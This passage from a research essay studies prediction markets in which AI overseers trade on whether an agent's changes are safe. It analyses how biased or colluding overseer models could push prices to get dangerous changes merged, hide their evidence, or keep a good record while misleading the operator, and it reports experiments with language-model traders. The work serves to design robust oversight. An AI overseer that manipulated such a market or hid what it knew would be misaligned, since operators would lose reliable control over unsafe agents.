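However, the overseer may not have to move the price as far as 0.3. If the operator merges every change priced below 0.5, the overseer can stop just below 0.5, which costs it less.

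| Honest estimate | Price after the push | Expected loss | *b* needed to deter it | Operator's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.534*b* | 1.87*B* | 1.30*B* |
| 0.8 | Just below 0.5 | 0.193*b* | 5.19*B* | 3.60*B* |
| 0.6 | Just below 0.5 | 0.020*b* | 50*B* | 34*B* |

Close cases are the most expensive to protect, although a wrong verdict usually does less harm in them.

If the overseer gains a little from every point by which the price falls, no subsidy removes the distortion completely. Close to the honest estimate, the expected loss grows with the square of the distance, while the benefit grows in proportion to the distance, so the overseer always gains from a small push. Suppose the overseer's benefit is 1 minus the final price. If it believes the probability is 0.8 and trades last, it moves the price to 0.55 when *b* is 1 and to 0.78 when *b* is 10.

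The operator could instead compensate the overseer when a decision goes against it. Boutilier (2011) notes in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that paying experts their net utility removes any incentive to misreport, though this may be expensive. In the payments case, the overseer would receive *B* whenever the operator blocked the change.

Both remedies require the operator to know *B*, which is difficult if the preference is a by-product of training. They also require the overseer to care about its payments. If it no longer does after training, no value of *b* is large enough. Peer prediction doesn't avoid the problem either. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) found no peer prediction model that handles outside incentives of this kind.

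### Learning from an overseer with a known bias

A biased overseer may still reveal what it knows if the others allow for its bias. Chen and colleagues study an LMSR market in which trader A trades once and then trader B trades once. Trader A also receives an outside payoff that depends on the final price, and both traders know this.

In one of their examples, reversed here so that A wants a low price, A has either good or bad news about the change. A's honest estimate is 0.36 after good news and 0.46 after bad news. With *b* = 1, A's outside payoff is 1 minus the final price. Whatever B has seen, B's estimate is 0.1 lower after good news from A than after bad news.

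If B assumed A's trades were honest, A would lie after bad news. Moving the price to 0.36 would cost A only 0.02 in expected market payments and gain it 0.1 outside the market, so B can't trust a price of 0.36. But moving the price to 0.253 after bad news would cost A 0.1, which cancels the outside gain. After good news, the same move would cost A only 0.03, because its honest estimate is then closer to 0.253.

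This allows an equilibrium in which A moves the price to 0.253 after good news and to 0.46 after bad news, so B can tell which news A has and sets the correct final price. A has to exaggerate its good news to be believed, much as able workers in Michael Spence's job market model get a costly education to prove their ability.

Chen and colleagues prove that such a revealing equilibrium exists under the LMSR if and only if A would push the price at least as far to convince B it has good news when it does as when it has bad news. This condition always holds when the overseers' observations are independent, but it can fail when they are related. Suppose changes are nearly always unsafe, A and B nearly always have conflicting news, and a change is certain to be safe if both have good news. When A has bad news, B probably has good news, so A can convince B that the change is safe by pretending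 to have good news too. When A has good news, B probably has bad news, and the price will end near 1 whether or not B believes A. A would therefore pay more to convince B of a lie than of the truth, so no costly move can prove that A is honest.

A can also hide some or all of its information in equilibrium, even when a revealing equilibrium exists. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the revealing one, including that it maximises the traders' total payoff, counting A's outside payoff. This argument requires each further movement of the price in A's favour to be worth at least as much to A as the one before. A rule that merges every change priced below 0.5 fails this condition, because moving the price from 0.4 to 0.3 gains A nothing.

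Revelation becomes harder if B doesn't know whether A is biased. An unbiased A with good news moves the price to 0.36, because it has no outside payoff. A biased A with bad news can copy that move. Chen and colleagues prove that if the outside payoff is large enough, no equilibrium reveals everything, however small the chance that A is biased. The theorem doesn't quantify the lost information, and B has little reason to discount A's trades if bias is rare. Uncertainty about A's bias is the more realistic case for oversight, since an operator that knew an overseer favoured the agent would probably replace it.

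*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator whose target price the other traders do not know. Greater uncertainty about the target can also make prices more accurate on average, because it increases the profit from informed trading, which encourages traders to gather information. In Chen and colleagues' market, by contrast, only A can obtain A's evidence.

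### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They paid half the traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. Everybody knew there were manipulators, but not who they were. The manipulators tried to raise prices, but the other traders compensated by accepting lower ones, and prices remained as accurate as before.

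*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) gives two reasons why this test may have been too easy. The other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price. The manipulators also bore their own trading losses, so each would have preferred to let the others push it. In a later experiment, Oprea and colleagues rewarded manipulators for misleading observers who watched the market and forecast the asset's value. Those manipulators also bore their own losses, and they didn't make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

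Deck and colleagues tested manipulators who lost nothing when their trades lost money. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and each clue was right two-thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two possibilities. In 16 of the 20 periods with the manipulation treatment, there was also a manipulator with plenty of cash who knew the true value and whose pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong answer. The manipulators destroyed the market's ability to aggregate information and misled the forecasters.

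Each treatment had only one session, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result fits the calculation above, in which losses do not deter a trader that ignores them. Unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative, but an LMSR has no such offers.

### The cost of suspicion

Manipulation can also do harm by making people distrust a correct price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested this with 14 groups of twelve students. In each group, eight students traded securities on three possible states, with clues distributed as in Plott and Sunder's markets. The other four, called managers, saw the trading prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 units if the policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it did not, and earned 100 if the group kept the status quo.

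In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators. Each earned 1,000 if the managers chose the policy for a state that the manipulators knew to be false. This was a strong incentive, since a trader's starting cash and securities were worth only 250. In half the groups, everybody learned at the start of each round whether there were manipulators. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

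| | No manipulators, managers know | No manipulators, managers unsure | Manipulators, managers know | Manipulators, managers unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Groups that chose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

The second column shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices pointed to the right answer as often as before, but managers trusted them less. If each vote had decided the policy, managers would have earned 237 on average. They would have earned 374 by always following the highest price. The fall in the share of right policies could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but the rise in status quo votes from 2% to 13% is less likely to be (p = 0.045).

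Manipulators confused the market more than they pushed it to the wrong answer. Suppose the true state is Y, and the manipulators buy the X security even though they know the state is not X. The four traders who know only that the state is not Z now see demand for both X and Y and can't tell which is genuine. The two honest traders who share the manipulators' clue can work out that the state is Y, but they are too few to correct the prices.

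The managers made this worse by overreacting. When they knew there were manipulators, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy other than the one the prices favoured. Their votes earned them less on average than the 100 they could have had by ignoring the market, although following the highest price would have earned them more than 100. The highest price was usually right when it was far above the others. In the markets with manipulators where it was at least four times the second highest, it was right in 25 of 28 cases.

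Choo and colleagues argue that manipulators could do less damage in earlier experiments because the single-security markets didn't fully aggregate information to begin with. Their own markets did, and they also offered much larger rewards for manipulation relative to the traders' stakes.

An operator could guard against its own overreaction by deciding in advance how it will act on each price. In the groups that were unsure about manipulators, always following the highest price would have earned 242 on average. But a biased overseer can learn from a fixed rule how far it has to push the price, so the operator may want to keep the exact threshold secret.

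### Small pushes in real markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on Manifold, a site where users bet on questions such as elections and the progress of AI. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups, then raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first, lowered it by 5 in the second and left the third alone. This created a 10-point price gap between the first two groups.

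| Time after the trade | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders therefore undid less than half of the push in two months. They undid 33% of it in the first week in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. They undid 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, compared with 23% in the rest, though this difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.096).

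Manifold users traded in a currency that they could give to charity but not withdraw. When the site introduced markets in a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of those markets, pushing prices by 4 points, and got broadly similar results.

Earlier field studies had found that prices recovered quickly. In one, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be, which would make manipulation easier to recognise. In political markets, researchers mostly had to study past attempts at manipulation without knowing what the price would have been otherwise. Rasooly and Rozzi used hundreds of markets and a control group, so they could detect small effects that lasted. A manipulated change of 5 points may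 also last because the new price still looks plausible.

Under their model, the slow recovery has two causes. Traders are risk-averse and have limited money, so they correct only part of an error. They may also treat the price as evidence. In a simulation with eleven traders who didn't treat the price as evidence, the price recovered about 40% of the push. When the traders adopted the current price as their own belief, it didn't recover at all.

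The log overseer in the payments case had to learn from the price to see why the side route mattered, but a trader who moves the price dishonestly can mislead an overseer that learns this way. The operator could ask each overseer for a private estimate before showing it the price. A large price move that no private estimate supports would then be worth investigating, although an honest overseer with a decisive fact could also cause one.

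### Overseers with a shared aim

Several overseers may want the same wrong verdict, especially if they are copies of one model. Traders can also collude just to make more money. Dou and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which the traders were programs that used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error which actions earned the most. According to Galanis, the traders colluded, which weakened competition and made the markets less efficient.

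Collusion for profit should do less harm under a market scoring rule. The scores of the forecasts between the first and the last cancel out, so overseers that share their winnings do best by ending at their honest pooled estimate and have no reason to bluff each other.

This no longer holds if the traders can influence settlement. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market with two traders whose votes help determine the payout. In the collusive equilibrium, the first trader moves the price only part of the way towards the outcome it will vote for. Under the logarithmic rule, it can earn 0.47 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8. The second trader then earns 0.22 by moving it to 1 and voting the same way. The operator pays the full 0.69 whatever the traders know. An operator should therefore not let overseers that trade take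 part in the audit. Coordinated reports are a danger in peer prediction for the same reason.

If the overseers share an aim outside the market, the cancellation reduces each one's loss from manipulation. Three overseers that leave the price at 0.3 when their evidence supports 0.8 lose a total of 0.534*b*, the same as one overseer would. If each values the merge at *B*, they gain a total of 3*B*. To deter them, the operator needs *b* to be more than 5.6*B* and must be prepared to lose up to 3.9*B*. The manipulators in the 2006 experiment had a reason to leave the losses to others, but copies of a model with a common goal may have no such reason.

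One honest overseer can undo the push if it has the right evidence and trades after the others. It expects to earn 0.534*b* by moving the price from 0.3 back to 0.8. The operator can draw the trading order at random so that a biased overseer cannot count on trading last. But in the payments case, only one overseer has read the gateway's configuration, and if that overseer lies, the other two have no evidence to contradict it.

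The operator could give each important file to at least two overseers, preferably built on different models. This costs more, but it also gives the overseers a reason to trade early. It doesn't help if all of them want the price to be wrong.

The operator can also look at each overseer's earnings over many settled cases. An overseer that regularly pushes prices the wrong way should lose money on average, while an honest one with useful evidence should make money. But an overseer that earns 0.2*b* on each of a thousand routine changes can give up 0.534*b* to get one dangerous change merged and still have an excellent record.

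## Laboratory markets with language models as traders

Galanis tested whether language models can work out from a price what other traders know. Panels of three models took turns trading under the LMSR in 4,076 markets, 3,500 in January 2026 and 576 in April. The three models' combined private information always settled the question, and every question was separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem the price should reach the truth. It usually did in the easier markets but seldom in the hardest ones, even with the most capable models tested in April.

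### Four markets built from three facts

The security paid 1 if a company's profits exceeded a million. The payoff depended on three facts, here called A, B and C: whether the company's sales in each of three countries would exceed a million. Each fact had an independent 50% chance of being true. The prompt gave every trader this information, along with how the facts determined the payoff and which traders would learn which facts. Galanis combined these elements in four ways.

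| Structure | What each trader knows | The security pays 1 if | Facts that were true | Correct price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own fact | At least two facts are true | A, B and C | 1 |
| Medium | Its own fact | All three are true | A and B | 0 |
| Hard | Its own fact | All three are true | A, B and C | 1 |
| Very hard | The other two traders' facts | Exactly two are true | A, B and C | 0 |

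Each market had three, six or nine rounds, so each model had one, two or three turns, always in the same order. Each model started with £1,000, and *b* was 100. Galanis also varied the opening price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), whether traders could post public comments, and whether the prompt told them to maximise their payment for the current round or for the whole market. The models had no memory of earlier turns, so each prompt repeated the trading history and the model's own private notes.

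The January markets used eight models, from the small open-weight gemma3:4b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight teams each consisted of three copies of one model, and four were mixed.

### Learning from a price that doesn't move

If each trader moves the price to its honest estimate and everybody knows this, the price reaches the truth once each trader has had a turn.

| Structure | After trader 1 | After trader 2 | After trader 3 |
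|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Very hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the easy structure, trader 1 knows that A is true. The security then pays unless B and C are both false, so trader 1 estimates its value at 0.75. If A had been false, the estimate would have been 0.25, so trader 2 can infer from the price that A is true. Trader 2 also knows that B is true, so it moves the price to 1, and trader 3 has no reason to change it.

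In the very hard structure, trader 1 sees that B and C are true. The security pays only if A is false, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. It would also set the price at 0.5 if only one of B and C were true. If both were false, fewer than two facts would be true, so it would set the price at 0. The others can therefore infer from a price of 0.5 that at least one of B and C is true.

Trader 2 sees A and C. Its best price now depends on what it sees:

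| A | C | Trader 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 |
| False | True | 0.5 |
| True | False | 1 |
| False | False | 0 |

Both facts are true, so trader 2 leaves the price at 0.5. Trader 3 should infer that C is true, because trader 2 would otherwise have moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 already knows that A and B are true, so it can conclude that all three are and should move the price to 0, which earns it £69. Trader 2 earns nothing, although its decision not to trade revealed that C is true.

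This is a version of the "dirty faces" or "muddy children" puzzle, which *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces through two centuries of logical and literary publications. In the variant that Galanis describes, three girls all wear red hats, and each sees only the other two. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red and asks each girl in turn whether she knows the colour of her own hat. The first doesn't know, so she must see at least one red hat. The second would then know that hers was red if she saw a white hat on the third girl. The second doesn't know either, so the third girl can infer that her own hat is red. In the market, a price of 0.5 takes the place of "I don't know".

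The question is difficult but separable. In Ostrovsky's test, each trader can get −1 point if both facts it sees are true, −10 if both are false, and 4 if they differ. The traders' points add up to 7 when exactly two facts are true, and to −3, −2 or −30 when three, one or none are true. The total is therefore positive when the answer is 1 and negative when it is 0, as the test requires for every price strictly between 0 and 1.

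### What the January markets achieved

In the first 1,772 markets, the median final price implied a probability for the truth of close to 1 in the easy and medium structures, about 0.75 in the hard one and about 0.5 in the very hard one. Many markets had large errors that the medians don't show. In the next table, a market counts as having reached the truth if its final price was within 0.1 of the correct price, and as confidently wrong if its final price was more than 0.9 away.

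| January 2026 | Reached the truth | Ended within 0.1 of 0.5 | Confidently wrong | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 0.09 |
| Medium | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| Hard | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 0.35 |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 0.44 |

The opening prices had a mean squared error of about 0.28, so in the two harder structures, an operator who relied on the final price would have done worse on average than one who relied on the opening price.

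Teams with higher scores on a general capability index made fewer extreme errors, but their median result was no better. The weaker teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structure, although the correct price was 1 in one structure and 0 in the other. These teams may have become more optimistic when they saw facts that were true. Each structure used only one combination of true facts, so such a habit can look like skill in one structure and failure in another.

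The medium structure is also a weaker test than it seems. Trader 3 has the information that C is false, which settles the question, and always trades last. The market therefore reaches the truth if trader 3 trades on that information, even if no trader has inferred anything from the price. Even so, about three in ten markets failed in January.

The hard structure is closer to what an operator would worry about. Suppose an agent can escape only if three safeguards have all failed, and each overseer inspects one. In seven of the eight possible combinations of intact and failed safeguards, at least one overseer finds its safeguard intact and knows that the agent can't escape. Galanis's hard market corresponds to the eighth, in which all three have failed and no overseer can tell this alone. A confidently wrong price would then mean that the panel is almost certain the agent is contained even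 though every safeguard has failed.

### Trades that did not match beliefs

Some errors had little to do with reasoning about other traders. Galanis reproduces the record of one easy market in which trader 1 correctly worked out that the probability was 0.75. It needed to buy 110 "yes" shares to move the price there from 0.5, but it bought 534, which took the price to 0.995. It wrote in its private note that the price was still below its estimate. At a probability of 0.75, the trade had an expected loss of about £65, whereas buying 110 shares would have had an expected gain of £13.

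The other two traders then bought 500 shares each. The answer was yes, so this market counts as a success, but the same trades would have left the price close to 1 even if the answer had been no. A first move to 0.995 is also much harder to interpret than a move to 0.75, because a trader that overshoots this far might have bought for almost any reason.

The prompt may have contributed to the mistake. It listed how far the price would move for purchases of up to 20 shares, and for purchases of about a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the shares the trader could afford. From an opening price of 0.5, buying 20 shares would raise the price to 0.55 and buying a quarter of the maximum would raise it to about 0.94, so no listed purchase would bring it close to 0.75. An operator can avoid this problem by asking each overseer for a probability and calculating the overseer's trade from it.

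The prompt also had the models state their trade before their reasoning, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose its trade before writing any argument for it. Reversing the order would take almost no effort.

The average trader in the first wave lost £46, whereas honest and accurate trading would have earned £25. After adjustment for other factors, the first trader lost about £58 and the second about £100, while the third gained about £20. The payments for intermediate forecasts cancel, so a team can lose money only if its final price gives the truth a lower probability than the opening price did. Measured by the logarithmic score, the teams' final prices were on average worse than the opening prices.

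Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit on average. A trader earned about £14 more for each extra point it scored on the capability index and about £11 less for each extra point in its team's average, so earnings depended mainly on how capable a trader was relative to its team.

The advantage of trading third is harder to interpret, because Galanis never varied the order. Each model in the mixed teams always had the same position, so in two of the four teams the weakest model traded last in every market. Drawing the order at random for each market would have separated the effects of model and position. The gap between the second and third positions is also highly significant if every market counts as independent evidence (p < 0.001), but only marginally significant if the twelve teams are the independent units (p = 0.076).

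### Comments, instructions and feedback

Allowing public comments didn't make prices more accurate in the January markets, even though three honest sentences would have settled any of these questions. The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate improvement on average. In the market with the 534 shares, each trader said in its first comment that the probability was high, and none mentioned the fact it knew.

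The prompt instructed each trader to maximise its own payoff and let it decide what to make public, so we can infer little from the result about overseers that an operator instructs to state their evidence. In Li and colleagues' discussion experiments, models could use a fact once it had been mentioned.

Telling the traders to think about the whole market, and not just the current round, also made no detectable difference, as the theorem predicts. But the traders may have been unable to carry out a plan. The evidence is also weaker in the hard structure, where the experiment couldn't have reliably detected a substantial improvement in the typical market even if the instruction had removed all of that market's error. It could have detected one in the very hard structure.

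Extra rounds didn't help either. The opening price had no clear effect on average, but in the very hard structure the worst markets did worse when they opened closer to the correct price. The correct price there is 0 and the closest opening price was 0.3, which an honest first trader had to raise to 0.5. The other traders might have mistaken this rise for good news.

In January, Galanis ran 1,728 more markets with a prompt that summarised the first wave's results, including that accuracy fell in more complex markets and that comments had made no difference. Prices didn't become more accurate. The summary contained general findings and no worked example of how to learn from a price, so it may not have given the models much to use.

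It did change what the traders wrote. The gap in length between their private notes and public comments grew by about 15 words, and they became more likely to hide or misstate their facts. An operator that shows overseers statistics about past markets could have the same problem, particularly if the statistics suggest that overseers don't benefit from being open.

### Did the traders withhold information?

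In the January markets that allowed comments, private notes averaged 84 words and public comments averaged 40. This is weak evidence that traders withheld information, since a private note may be longer just because it contains the calculations. Galanis therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each comment revealed the trader's private fact, left it out or stated the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the traders, so it judged some of its own comments, and any blind spot it had while trading could also have affected its judgments.

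By this measure, the traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 than in the rounds between. This pattern does not fit planning, even though markets ended after one of those rounds. A trader that planned ahead would reveal its fact at its own last turn, when it has no later profit to protect. In a nine-round market, traders 1 and 2 have their last turns in rounds 7 and 8, and neither became noticeably more open then. Trader 3 became more open in round 6, although it still had a turn in round 9.

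The traders may have treated any multiple of three as a possible ending. But rounds 3, 6 and 9 were also always trader 3's turns, so trader 3 may just have been more open than the others. The fixed order makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right. Neither involves traders reasoning backwards from their own last opportunity, which the theory of withholding assumes they do.

These measures cover only comments, but an overseer can also withhold information by not trading on it. The stronger January teams' prices stayed close to the honest path in the easy and medium structures, so there is little sign that those teams delayed trading on what they knew. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but models that plan better might behave differently.

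### The April 2026 models

In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three teams each consisted of copies of a single model, and a fourth had one copy of each model.

| April 2026 | Reached the truth | Ended within 0.1 of 0.5 | Confidently wrong | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 |
| Medium | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
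| Hard | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% | 0.29 |
| Very hard | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% | 0.29 |

The newer models did well in the easy structure, where prices that missed the truth were typically off by about 0.2, and they stopped making mistakes in the medium structure. In the hard structure, they reached the truth in about half the markets and were confidently wrong in nearly a fifth. In the sandbox example, a confidently wrong market would be a panel declaring the agent contained when all three safeguards have failed.

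In the very hard structure, they reached the truth no more often than the January models had, but they failed differently. Confident errors fell from 30.3% to 10.4%, and prices near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The four most capable January teams had already moved in this direction, with 9.0% confidently wrong and 56.2% near 0.5. These failures are less dangerous because an operator can respond to a price of 0.5 by investigating further. But the opening prices would still have given a mean squared error of about 0.28, so trading added nothing on average.

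Galanis's results don't show whether the models couldn't follow the logic or justifiably doubted that the other traders would follow it. Trader 3 should move the price to 0 only if it believes that trader 2 would have moved it had C been false. If it doubts that trader 2 reasons so carefully, it should leave the price near 0.5. A market like this can therefore fail even when every model in it could solve the puzzle, because none of them can rely on the others. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to replace the first two traders with a program that always sets the honest price and to tell the third trader about it.

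Developers have released stronger models since April, and these results don't set a limit on what those models could do in the same markets.

### How many steps of reasoning about others

Galanis compares the models' difficulties with those of people. In a 2001 dirty-faces experiment by Weber, almost everybody behaved as the theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the puzzle required more steps. Kneeland estimated in 2015 that 93% of people act rationally given their own beliefs, 44% also believe that others are rational and that those others believe the same of everyone else, and 22% go one step further. The typical market of January models broke down at about the same depth, when a trader had to reason about the information of two other traders rather than one.

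More recent evidence suggests that the number of steps isn't the obstacle. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models in August on games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A player who ignores the other requests 70. A player who expects the other to request 70 requests 68, one who expects 68 requests 66, and so on down to 50 after ten steps.

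In one version of the test, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models when the opponent's moves were least random.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Depth inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting money | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| A five-player version played in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
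| An auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all the lowest figures in the middle column. It calculated each step correctly, but when the chain was long it usually stopped one step short. When given the description, the other three models, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, were right in at least 71% of cases in every game. When given only past moves, all four models did badly in two of the games, although most of their answers in the auction were within one step of the right one.

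An overseer in a market is usually in the second situation, with far fewer than 30 moves to learn from. An operator can bring overseers closer to the first situation by telling each one which models the others are, what instructions they have and how they turn beliefs into trades. For trader 3 in the very hard market, the most useful information would be a list of what trader 2 would do in each case. A program can produce that list when the operator knows the information structure. In real reviews the operator often won't know it, so the overseers have to guess what the others have seen and how well they reason.

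Zhang and Sarkar also found that models were more accurate when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, accuracy was 21.4% in those trials and 10.4% in the rest. The experiment did not control when the model reasoned this way, so some of the difference may be because those trials were easier. Even so, it would be easy to try asking each overseer to write down what the previous trader would have done with different evidence.

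### A familiar puzzle in an unfamiliar form

In a separate session, the January models described the dirty-faces puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them to. Yet none of the traders seems to have connected the puzzle with the market in its notes or comments. Galanis suggests that models may fail to recognise a problem when its form differs from the texts they were trained on.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this idea by changing the puzzle in two ways. They replaced the muddy children with, for example, gymnasts who learn which of the others have reached a final. They also changed who could see whom. In the standard puzzle, each of ten agents sees everyone but itself, and a simple formula gives the solution. If *k* children are muddy and the announcement is that at least *q* are, the muddy ones first know that they are muddy in round *k*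 − *q* + 1. When each agent sees only a random selection of the others, the formula no longer works, and a solver has to rule out possible cases round by round.

The new story made little difference in the standard puzzle. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.94 and 1 with either kind of story, on a scale that penalises both wrong and missed answers. With random views, they scored between 0.08 and 0.61. A new story alone therefore doesn't explain why models fail, though the puzzle is harder to recognise in a market, where prices replace spoken answers.

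The random views are also closer to real oversight, where each overseer has read a different but partly overlapping set of files. An operator shouldn't take success on textbook versions of such puzzles as evidence that a panel can learn from its own trades.

Gabay and colleagues left five other models out of their main analysis because they did no better than chance on the standard puzzle. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which also traded in Galanis's April markets. The prompt again asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation after it, so the score may reflect what the model could do without working through the problem first.

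### Asset markets without private information

Language models can look much more competent as traders when they don't need to infer anything from other traders. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment that reliably produces price bubbles among people. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% interest per period, or shares, which paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, each share was worth 14 in cash. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and every trader had the information to calculate this.

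Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models from 2023 and 2024, with 20 copies of the model trading in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. The mean squared distance from the correct price was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for GPT-4o. It ranged from 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 26 for GPT-3.5 among the other four models, and was 430 for the average price in the human markets. When the six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets and formed a modest bubble in the third.

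GPT-4o also traded in Galanis's January markets, where it lost money on average. Pricing an asset correctly from its description is evidently a different skill from learning what other traders know. In Henning and colleagues' markets, the instructions stated the final value of 14, so a trader could do well by ignoring the others.

Later experiments found less orderly prices. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026), prices rose above the asset's underlying value in the early rounds and later fell back, as they do in human bubbles. Trading was heaviest around the peak, so heavy trading coincided with the mispricing instead of correcting it. In *Machine Spirits* (April 2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues had six models forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. According to Galanis's summary, some groups settled on the underlying value, others produced speculative bubbles, and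 advanced models learned to exploit simpler ones.

Bubbles are a greater concern in a market that settles on its own final price, where the overseers have to predict one another, much as the traders in *Machine Spirits* did. If the market instead pays out on an audited answer, a trader that pushes the price too high loses money at settlement.

Models may also decline to trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (February 2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 agents private signals in a market modelled on Plott and Sunder's. In pilot runs, agents instructed to have a low tolerance for risk rarely used the prediction market and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so the main experiment excluded them. An operator that tells its overseers to be cautious could get the same result. The price would then stay unchanged only because the overseers preferred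 not to bet, and the other overseers could learn nothing from it.

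## Shared errors, and markets compared with voting, averaging and debate

A mechanism can only combine information that differs between overseers. Copies of one model tend to notice and miss the same things. Overseers from different companies may do so too, because their developers train them on much of the same text in similar ways.

### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

Suppose each of *N* overseers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two overseers have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

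$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/*N*. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent overseers whose average would be equally noisy:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

| Overseers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

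The effective number of overseers stays below 1/ρ, however many the operator adds. When the correlation ρ is 0.7, going from ten overseers to a thousand barely increases the effective number.

Shared errors can also make a market too confident. Suppose three copies read the same log line and each estimates a probability of 0.8. The first moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If the second treats this price as independent evidence, it moves the price to 0.94, and the third, making the same mistake, moves it to 0.98. A trader that knew the others were copies reading the same line would leave the price at 0.8.

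### Why copies of one model fail together

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, traded under the LMSR. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. The paper also says a market of 1,000 agents would be worth 1.4 independent forecasters, but this figure is calculated from the formula, since the largest market tested had 40 agents.

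These copies had no private information, so the market had little to combine except random variation in their answers. Overseers that have read different files should do better, because some of each overseer's errors come from not having read certain files.

The same paper traces much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that raters preferred. The method tested was direct preference optimisation. If training pushes a model towards one answer, copies of the model will tend to give that answer even when they respond independently. The clearest evidence comes from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after preference training.

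| Version of Tulu 3 | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 0.56 | 64.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 0.80 | 66.7% |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 0.47 | 67.9% |
| 70 billion parameters, after | 0.75 | 78.1% |

In another pair of models, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64. However, the earlier version was right only 54% of the time on two-answer questions, so many of its answers were close to guesses, which are uncorrelated.

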